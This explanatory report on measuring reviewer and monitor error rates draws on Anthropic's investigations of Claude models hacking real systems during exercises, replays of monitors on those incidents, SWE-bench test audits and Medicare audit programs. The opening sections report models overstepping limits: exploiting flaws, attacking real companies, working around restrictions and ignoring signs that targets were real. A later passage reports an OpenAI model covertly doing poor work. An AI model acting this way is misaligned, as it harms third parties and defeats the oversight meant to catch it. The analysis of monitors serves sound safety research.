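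The scan's result also depends on the severity threshold. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases the company considers significantly less severe. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact. Because these cases are only examples, they can't be used to estimate how often Claude does these things.

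### One set of incidents, two verdicts

The July report called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model in a test). Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for Claude to mistake real systems for part of the exercise, because the prompt had said there was no internet access.

Anthropic had changed its mind by August 31, when it described two alignment problems alongside the security failure. Its more detailed September assessment concluded that Claude had often disregarded or misread evidence that its targets were real, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

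Several experiments led to the new verdict. In one, researchers took the results that Mythos 5 had received from other computers during its run and showed them, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. Some of this gap comes from differences in setup rather than bias. The researchers asked the copies directly, and the copies had not read the prompt stating that there was no internet access.

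Another experiment avoided both problems. Researchers replayed the run many times from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, with and without added signs that the system was real. The signs raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package to the real registry.

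Replays also undermined the most reassuring part of the July report, that the internal research model had stopped its attack once it recognized a real company. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so the original outcome was unusual. The July report had warned against drawing conclusions from isolated incidents.

The Opus 4.7 incident had a different explanation. The model recognized that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. It took some action against the company's site in 69% of replays. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were read-only.

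AI graders scored much of this material, and Anthropic could not check all of their verdicts by hand. It therefore trusts comparisons between versions of an experiment more than the absolute percentages, because a grader's mistakes partly cancel out in a comparison.

The change of verdict affected what Anthropic needed to fix. Better containment is enough if a network was left open by mistake, but a reckless model also needs better training. Anthropic now thinks it should have included in Mythos 5's training some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. An operator who codes each reversal once and then discards the transcript could not make this kind of correction.

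Anthropic was still judging its own models, and it had to correct the September assessment a day after publication. It had first reported that the internal research model entered several neighboring systems, when the model had entered only one. METR's investigation is meant to provide an outside view. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It runs for an initial eight weeks, but METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026.

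METR staff published a different review in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's August risk report using only its internal version. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto it but made no redactions. Reviewers who rely only on a report can find weak arguments in it, but they are unlikely to find an incident that it leaves out.

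### Replaying monitors on known incidents

Once an operator has confirmed some bad outputs, it can run other reviewers on the same records to see which would have flagged them. Anthropic did this with the first three incidents, using three kinds of monitor. Its cyber classifiers block misuse of released models for hacking. The auto-mode classifier checks each action of the company's coding agent before it runs. The offline monitor checks transcripts afterwards, mainly for sabotage but also for unusually reckless actions like these.

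| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto-mode classifier | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% of actions | Denied 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions; probably missed the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident |

The perfect score in the first row is the least informative, because a reviewer that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero. The cyber classifiers flagged the task almost as soon as they had processed the instructions, before Claude had done anything, because it was a hacking exercise. They would presumably have blocked the harmless runs as well, which is why Anthropic doesn't use them in these tests.

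The auto-mode classifier and the offline monitor each caught two of the three incidents. The 95% interval for the share of such incidents that each would catch runs from 9% to 99%. They missed different incidents, so together they would have caught all three, but three cases are too few to show whether they usually miss different incidents.

The error rate also depends on whether one counts actions or incidents. The Mythos 5 run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. If the offline monitor flagged 1% of them, it raised about 19 flags, and a single flag might be enough to catch the incident if a person reviewed every one. But if the monitor also flags 1% of actions in harmless runs, nobody would have a reason to single out this run. Anthropic would have to measure that false-alarm rate by replaying the monitor on a random sample of harmless runs too.

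A replay can't fully show what would have happened, because a blocked model goes on to do something else. Anthropic ran a limited number of continuations after a block. In these, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again.

Anthropic also reports that new monitors, which can stop a run as it happens, reliably catch these behaviors. It built them after the incidents, so this result has the same weakness as the four-out-of-four result. Testing a monitor on the incidents that shaped it can show that it works as intended, but not how well it will catch the next kind of failure, which may not look like an attack. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed cases where one of its models covertly did poor work.

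A second reviewer can also wrongly dismiss a correct flag. During the spring, Anthropic's automated monitors checked its training environments for tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The monitor was the first reviewer and the person was the second, so each wrong dismissal was a false reversal. Anthropic does not say how many there were, but it has tightened the criteria for dismissing a flag. Operators who rely on people to confirm an AI critic's objections should occasionally have someone else check the rejected objections.

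### Nine runs out of 43

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, produced a figure with a much clearer denominator. It gave Mythos 5 a similar hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

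That is 21% of AISI's runs, with a 95% interval of 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. It is nearly 5,000 times the July rate of six in 141,006. The gap is weak evidence about whether Claude behaved worse in AISI's tests, because every AISI run had an internet connection and used a model that later proved unusually reckless. The 141,006 runs covered many models and tasks, and many may never have been online.

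The 21% is the share of outputs that were bad (b in the formula that connects the error rates), not the share of bad outputs that a reviewer missed. It applies to one model, with its cyber safeguards turned off, on one exercise. To get a miss rate from the same runs, AISI could give all 43 transcripts to a monitor and count how many of the nine bad runs it approved. The other 34 would show how often the monitor objects to acceptable runs.

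Anthropic has since built simulated versions of the incidents, for which the total number of runs is also known. Across 150 runs of a hacking exercise that could not be solved within its stated limits, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, so Anthropic warns that the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. Anthropic also doesn't know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use, so the rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting harm.

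METR (2026) also checked its own evaluations, and wrote in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is reassuring, but Anthropic's July search shows why an initial scan should not be treated as conclusive. Setting an upper limit on the error rate would also require knowing the number of runs scanned and the scan's recall.

### When an automated test is the first reviewer

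Coding benchmarks are easier to audit because people can examine the rule that produced each decision. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, each with hidden tests that approve or reject a model's patch. These tests serve as the first review. They cost very little to run and are applied consistently, but they can require the wrong behavior.

In 2024, OpenAI had three experts examine each of 1,699 problems and removed the ones with unfair tests or unclear instructions. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified had passed this review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of them. These were not a random sample, because OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on each of the 500 problems and selected the ones it did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers examined each selected problem,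 and another team re-checked every flaw they reported.

Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of all the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one problem, the task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code, and the tests require a new function with a particular name that the instructions never mention, so a working patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions didn't ask for. One set of tests covers three bug fixes, but the instructions describe only one. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

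The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because problems that a model fails repeatedly are more likely to have unfair tests. The rate represents 82 flawed problems, so the flawed share of the benchmark is between 16.4%, if the other 362 problems are all sound, and 88.8%, if they are all flawed. If the problems o3 solved consistently are flawed no more often than the others, the upper limit falls to 59.4%.

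These numbers also imply that, by the later standard, the 2024 experts were wrong to keep at least one in six of the 500 problems, each of which three people had approved. The later reviewers had evidence that the 2024 experts lacked, since 64 attempts by a capable model show where correct solutions get stuck.

Reviewing only the problems that models fail can miss flawed problems that models solve every time, because a model that remembers the answer can pass an unfair test. OpenAI found that the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve, and in one case its reasoning included a detail that the tests required but the instructions left out.

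The share of flawed problems also differs from the share of wrong rejections. A test that requires a particular function name will reject good patches that use another name, but it will also reject patches that don't work. The audit shows that the tests reject correct work and explains why, but it doesn't give a false-rejection rate for patches. Engineers would have to judge a random sample of the rejected patches to estimate that rate.

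OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that one too. An automated pipeline examined models' attempts, information about each task and records of failures, and flagged the tasks that seemed likely to be flawed. Selecting tasks this way is efficient for repairing a benchmark, but the share of flagged tasks that prove to be flawed measures the pipeline's precision, not the benchmark's quality.

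METR's review looked for the opposite error, false approvals. It found that maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the patches that passed the tests. Because the review included passing patches that nobody had complained about, its result is closer to a false-approval rate than anything else in this section, if poor code quality counts as an error.

The two audits of SWE-bench are compatible, because a test can be too strict about a function's name and too lenient about everything else in the same patch. But their results can't be combined into one error rate, since OpenAI counted problems and METR counted patches. To estimate how often the tests reject correct patches and how often they accept incorrect ones, researchers would have to draw passing and failing patches at random from the same models and give them to the same engineers, without revealing which had passed.

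## Combining challenges with a random audit and reporting the result

An operator that lets people contest decisions already pays for second reviews of the contested ones. Those reviews can contribute to an estimate of the error rate if the operator also samples the decisions that nobody contested. For approvals, the procedure is:

1. Set a deadline for challenges, such as 30 days after the decision, and wait for it to pass. Otherwise an approval could be in the random sample one week and among the challenges the next.
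2. Review every challenged approval.
3. Draw a random sample of the unchallenged approvals and review them by the same standard.
4. Have a trusted person confirm each reversal, so that false reversals don't inflate the count.
5. Scale up the errors in the random sample to cover all the unchallenged approvals, then add the errors among the challenged ones.

### The combined estimate

In the running example, 60 of the 9,566 approvals are bad. Suppose people challenge 191 approvals and the second review reverses 20 of them, or 10.5%. The operator then reviews a random 1,000 of the other 9,375 and finds four errors. Each of those reviews stands for 9.375 approvals, so the estimated number of bad approvals is

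20 + 4 × 9.375 = 57.5,

and 57.5 of 9,566 is 0.60%.

Only the second term is uncertain, because the operator counted the 20 bad approvals directly. Four errors in 1,000 give a 95% interval of 0.11% to 1.02%, or about 10 to 96 bad approvals among the unchallenged approvals. Adding 20 to each end gives 30 to 116, or roughly 0.3% to 1.2% of all approvals.

| Evidence | Reviews | Estimate for all approvals | Range |
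|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges alone | 191 | None | 0.2% to 98% |
| Random sample of unchallenged approvals alone | 1,000 | None (0.4% of unchallenged approvals) | 0.1% to 1.0% of unchallenged approvals |
| Both combined | 1,191 | 0.60% | 0.3% to 1.2% |
| Random sample of all approvals, with six errors | 1,000 | 0.60% | 0.2% to 1.3% |

The last row shows that a random audit works without any challenges. Adding the challenges makes the estimate more precise, and a simple random audit would need about 1,450 reviews to reach the same precision. The benefit depends on how many errors people challenge. The standard error would be about half as large if they had challenged 50 of the 60 bad approvals, but if they had challenged only two, the estimate would depend almost entirely on the random sample.

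Combining the challenges with the audit also makes it possible to estimate how selective the challengers are, which can't be done from the record of challenges alone. They contested about 35% of the bad approvals (20 of 57.5) and 1.8% of the sound ones, so a bad approval was about 19 times as likely to be challenged. Using this ratio to convert future reversal rates into error rates without further audits would be unreliable, because the 35% could be anywhere from 17% to 66%, and the ratio will change if the users or the appeal form change.

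The 0.60% estimate holds only if the second review finds every bad approval it examines. Its recall is probably higher for challenged approvals, because the challenger points to the flaw. If recall is 95% for those and 80% for the random sample, the estimate becomes 20/0.95 + 37.5/0.8 = 67.9 bad approvals, or 0.71%.

### After a model or policy changes

The operator needs a new estimate after any update to the AI system, the first reviewer or the policy, even if they have been using a confidence sequence. Ameur and colleagues prove their version of the confidence sequence for a frozen agent working on independently drawn tasks, and they explicitly exclude updates.

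Within one version, though, an operator who watches ordinary intervals on a dashboard will often see a change that hasn't happened. A confidence sequence prevents many of these false alarms. In 200 simulated audits, Ameur and colleagues recalculated the interval after each of 3,000 episodes. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every check in 53.5% of the audits, compared with 99.5% for the confidence sequence.

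Random audits are slow to detect changes when errors are rare. Suppose an update doubles the error rate among unchallenged approvals from 0.43% to 0.85%. The operator would need about 5,500 random reviews of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level.

Planted errors give a faster warning of a change in the first reviewer's skill. About 160 per version are enough to detect a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 45% with the same reliability. But they don't show whether the AI system has started to make more mistakes or new types of mistakes. A jump in the challenge rate or the reversal rate takes no extra work to notice but has many possible causes, so it is a reason to order more random reviews, not an estimate in itself.

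Medicare's review of home-health claims shows how hard these signals are to interpret. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers, reports that the reviewing contractor's accuracy fell from 100% to 97.7% between fiscal 2023 and 2024, while the share of claims overturned on first appeal rose from 35.4% to 51.6%. Two measures that worsen together are stronger evidence than one, but Oklahoma joined the program during fiscal 2024, so the contractor was also reviewing claims from providers new to the process. Separate figures for the original states would show how much of the change came from Oklahoma.

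A policy change can turn correct approvals into errors without any change in the AI system. For example, if a company reduces the number of times its code may attempt a failing card payment from three to two, previously approved code that makes three attempts becomes wrong. The operator can measure this effect by judging the same sample of older approvals under both policies.

### Weighting errors by harm

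The false-approval rate counts a misspelled label and a leaked customer database as one error each. This can be misleading, as shown by Medicare's records on recovery audit contractors, private companies that search for claims Medicare should not have paid. According to the *Appendices* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, medical equipment accounted for 40% of the claims on which the contractors collected overpayments in fiscal 2022, but 15% of the money. Hospitals and similar institutions accounted for 28% of the claims and 68% of the money. The average overpayment was about $850 for equipment and $5,400 for institutions, so a contractor that got more equipment claims right and more hospital claims wrong could improve its accuracy per claim while doing more financial damage.

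An operator should weight errors by harm when some errors do much more harm than others and the result will guide a decision about money or safety, such as whether to buy a better first reviewer. The unweighted rate is still more useful for comparing reviewers' skill. The operator should set the weights before the audit, because it is easy to decide afterwards that an embarrassing error was harmless.

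Weighted estimates can be very unstable. Suppose the 20 confirmed errors among the challenged approvals cost $50 each, and the four in the random sample cost $10, $10, $30 and $2,000. The estimated total is

20 × $50 + 9.375 × $2,050 = $20,219,

or $2.11 per approval. Without the $2,000 error, the estimate would have been $0.15. One approval out of 1,000 accounts for 93% of the total. To reduce this problem, the operator can sample approvals that could do a lot of damage more heavily, or review all of them.

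Even a weighted rate is unsuitable for the rarest and most severe errors. If exactly one of the 9,375 unchallenged approvals gives an attacker access to customer records, a random sample of 1,000 has an 89% chance of missing it. The operator will learn more by reviewing every approval of the dangerous type, planting severe errors to see whether the first reviewer stops them, and investigating near misses. It is better to report each severe error separately and describe how the operator searched for others, because averaging severe errors into a rate would hide them.

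### Challengers who keep a share of what they recover

Payment can encourage people to look hard for errors, but it also affects where they look and what they call an error. Medicare's recovery audit contractors are a large test of this. Medicare's claims-processing contractors handle more than a billion claims a year, and CMS's *Recovery Auditing in Medicare Fee-For-Service for Fiscal Year 2016* reports that people review less than 0.3% of them. The automated payment system therefore does the first review of nearly every claim, and the recovery auditors are adversarial second reviewers. In 2016 their basic fee for most types of claim was 10.4% to 14.4% of the money they corrected.

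Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, points out that the auditors choose the claims most likely to contain an error. In 2011 they found a wrong payment in 43% of the hospital stays they reviewed by hand. Medicare also checks a random sample of claims, and for fiscal 2016 that sample implied at least $41 billion in improper payments out of about $374 billion, or 11%. The two rates come from different years, and the first is a share of hospital stays while the second is a share of dollars, but the auditors' 43% clearly can't be used as an estimate of the error rate across all Medicare payments.

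Paying for reversals also rewards wrong ones. In the pilot program, auditors kept their fees even when an appeal overturned their findings, and GAO's *Medicare Recovery Audit Contracting* relays doctors' and hospitals' complaints that this made them too aggressive. The national program makes auditors refund the fee. That helps, but only for wrong findings that somebody appeals. If a share a of wrong findings is appealed and overturned, the auditor keeps the fee on the rest. To make wrong findings unprofitable on average, each overturned one would have to cost the auditor a refund plus a penalty of at least

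fee × (1 − a) / a.

The penalty must equal the fee if appeals overturn half of the wrong findings, and must be four times the fee if they overturn only a fifth.

An independent contractor checks the auditors for CMS by reviewing a random sample of their findings every month. The auditors' accuracy scores for fiscal 2022 ranged from 96.8% to 98.9%. Yet hospitals, doctors and suppliers won at least partly in 42% of first-level appeals that year (24,269 of 57,466). Even if they appealed mainly the findings most likely to be wrong, that can't easily explain the gap. Auditors collected overpayments on 208,770 claims, and even at the lowest accuracy score, only about 6,700 of those findings would be wrong, far fewer than the 24,269 overturned at least partly on appeal. The comparison is rough because some of the appeals concerned findings from earlier years.

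According to CMS, a correct finding can still lose on appeal because providers often add a missing billing code or send documents the auditor never received, and because the judges who hear later appeals don't have to follow all of the agency's guidance. CMS would like to report such corrections as a separate category, much as the coding scheme for reversals separates new evidence from substantive errors. Until it does, nobody outside the agency can tell how many of the 24,269 were real mistakes. The monthly sample includes only claims where the auditor found something wrong, so it measures false reversals but provides no evidence about recall.

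An operator who hires critics, human or AI, can largely avoid this problem by paying separately for challenges and for the random audit. Critics who choose their own targets can earn a bonus for each confirmed reversal and pay a penalty for each failed objection. Those who review the random sample should get a fixed fee per case, plus a bonus for each planted error they find, which rewards thoroughness without rewarding invented flaws.

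### First reviewers who profit from rejecting

Since January 2026, Medicare has also tested paying first reviewers by results. In a program called WISeR, companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments qualify for payment. MedPAC (2026), which advises Congress on Medicare, notes that these companies earn rewards for reducing unnecessary spending. HFMA, an association of healthcare finance staff, reports that the American Hospital Association puts the companies' share at 10–20% of the savings from denials and calls this a perverse incentive.

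CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. A clinician must review every denial, CMS audits the decisions, and companies receive nothing for a denial if an appeal or a new request overturns it. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, which makes challenges easy. But according to records that EFF, the digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit, a low score for accuracy and speed reduces a company's payment by only 5–10%. In the Medicare Advantage audit, people appealed only about a fifth of wrong denials within three months. If the same were true of WISeR and CMS's audits missed the rest, a company would keep most of what it earned from wrong denials.

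The records also show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, but not how many of those denials were wrong. A random audit could show that, if the auditors' pay didn't depend on what they found.

### Reviewers who know what will be audited

A first reviewer who can predict which decisions will get a second look may take more care over those. Shi found a clear case of this among hospitals, which decide whether to admit a patient before Medicare pays. From 2013, auditors could no longer question the need for a hospital stay if it crossed two midnights, counted from the patient's arrival in the emergency department. A stay that began just after midnight was less likely to cross two midnights than one that began just before, so it was more likely to be open to audit.

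Hospitals responded by admitting fewer of the patients who arrived after midnight, up to 25% fewer among those of middling severity. These patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days, which suggests that the threat of an audit mostly prevented unnecessary stays. This was good for Medicare, but an error rate calculated from the stays that auditors could question would understate the error rate among stays they couldn't.

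An operator should draw the random sample after the first reviewer has decided, and keep every decision eligible for selection. If the first reviewer is a model, its input should contain no marker, such as a special logging flag, that distinguishes audited sessions from others.

### Auditors who depend on their own score

At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, the quality office counted only undebatable errors, and the resulting accuracy rate affected the Board's funding. Curda recommends protections such as written procedures for the calculation, more than one person to carry it out, and records that let someone else repeat it. Under federal standards, agencies should also divide key duties among several people. For an AI system, one team could run the first reviewer, another draw the sample, and a third judge the cases.

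Curda also cites guidance from the Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent agency that recommends better government procedures. It advises agencies to check whether they decide similar cases consistently. The Social Security Administration has done this with "heat maps" that show whether an error is common among its judges or limited to one. The Board objected to a similar study, arguing that judges must be independent. An operator of an AI reviewer doesn't have this constraint and can submit the same output several times with slightly different wording. If the verdicts differ, at least one must be wrong, though matching verdicts can also all be wrong.

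### What a report must state

Readers need six pieces of information to interpret an error rate. The table fills them in for the running example.

| What to state | Running example |
|---|---|
| Population | 9,566 approvals by one version of the first reviewer, with rejections excluded |
| Selection rule | All 191 challenged approvals, plus 1,000 of the other 9,375 drawn at random after the deadline for challenges |
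| Standard of review | The output broke a written requirement, judged on all available evidence, and a trusted person confirmed it |
| Recall of the second review | Not measured; if it were 80%, the estimate would be 0.75% |
| Interval | 0.3% to 1.2% around an estimate of 0.60%, allowing for sampling error only |
| Unresolved cases | None |

The report should also include the raw counts so that readers can repeat the calculation. It should call the result a false-approval rate, not a miss rate.

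If some cases are unresolved, the error rate should be reported as a range. In the example, each unresolved challenge could raise the estimate by up to 0.01 percentage points, but each unresolved case in the random sample could raise it by up to 0.1, because it represents more than nine approvals. According to Shi's (2023) appendix, Medicare had a backlog of 800,000 appeals by mid-2014, and CMS offered hospitals 68% of the disputed money if they dropped all their appeals. Hospitals dropped almost 350,000, so nobody will ever rule on whether the auditors were right about those claims.

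Several signs suggest that a published rate doesn't deserve much trust:

- **The denominator is missing or flattering.** In fiscal 2013, appeals overturned 151,645 of the recovery auditors' findings. The official report gave this as 18.1% of appeals. Snell, in *CMS releases FY2013 RAC report to Congress*, gives the total as 836,849 appeals at all levels, and JD Supra, a legal-news site, points out that this may count some claims more than once. The same reversals were 30% of the 500,629 claims that providers first appealed, and about 9% of all findings of overpayment.
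- **Closed cases disappear from the total.** CMS reported that 41.9% of appeal decisions in fiscal 2016 went against the auditors. That leaves out 214,562 dismissed appeals, and including them would reduce the figure to 16%.
- **The score is perfect, but many challenges succeed.** The home-health contractor had an accuracy rate of 100% in the same year that 35.4% of its appealed claims were overturned. New evidence on appeal might explain this, but the report should say so.
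- **One side of a dispute collected the data.** Hospitals' own surveys suggested that 70% of appeals against the recovery auditors succeeded, while an inspector general found the program generally accurate, according to California Healthline's *OIG*.
- **Nobody else can reproduce the number.** This was true of two years of accuracy rates at the Board of Veterans' Appeals.
- **The rate improved just after the definition of an error, the selection rule or the audit team changed.** Unless someone has judged the same cases under both the old and new arrangements, the improvement may have nothing to do with the first reviewer.
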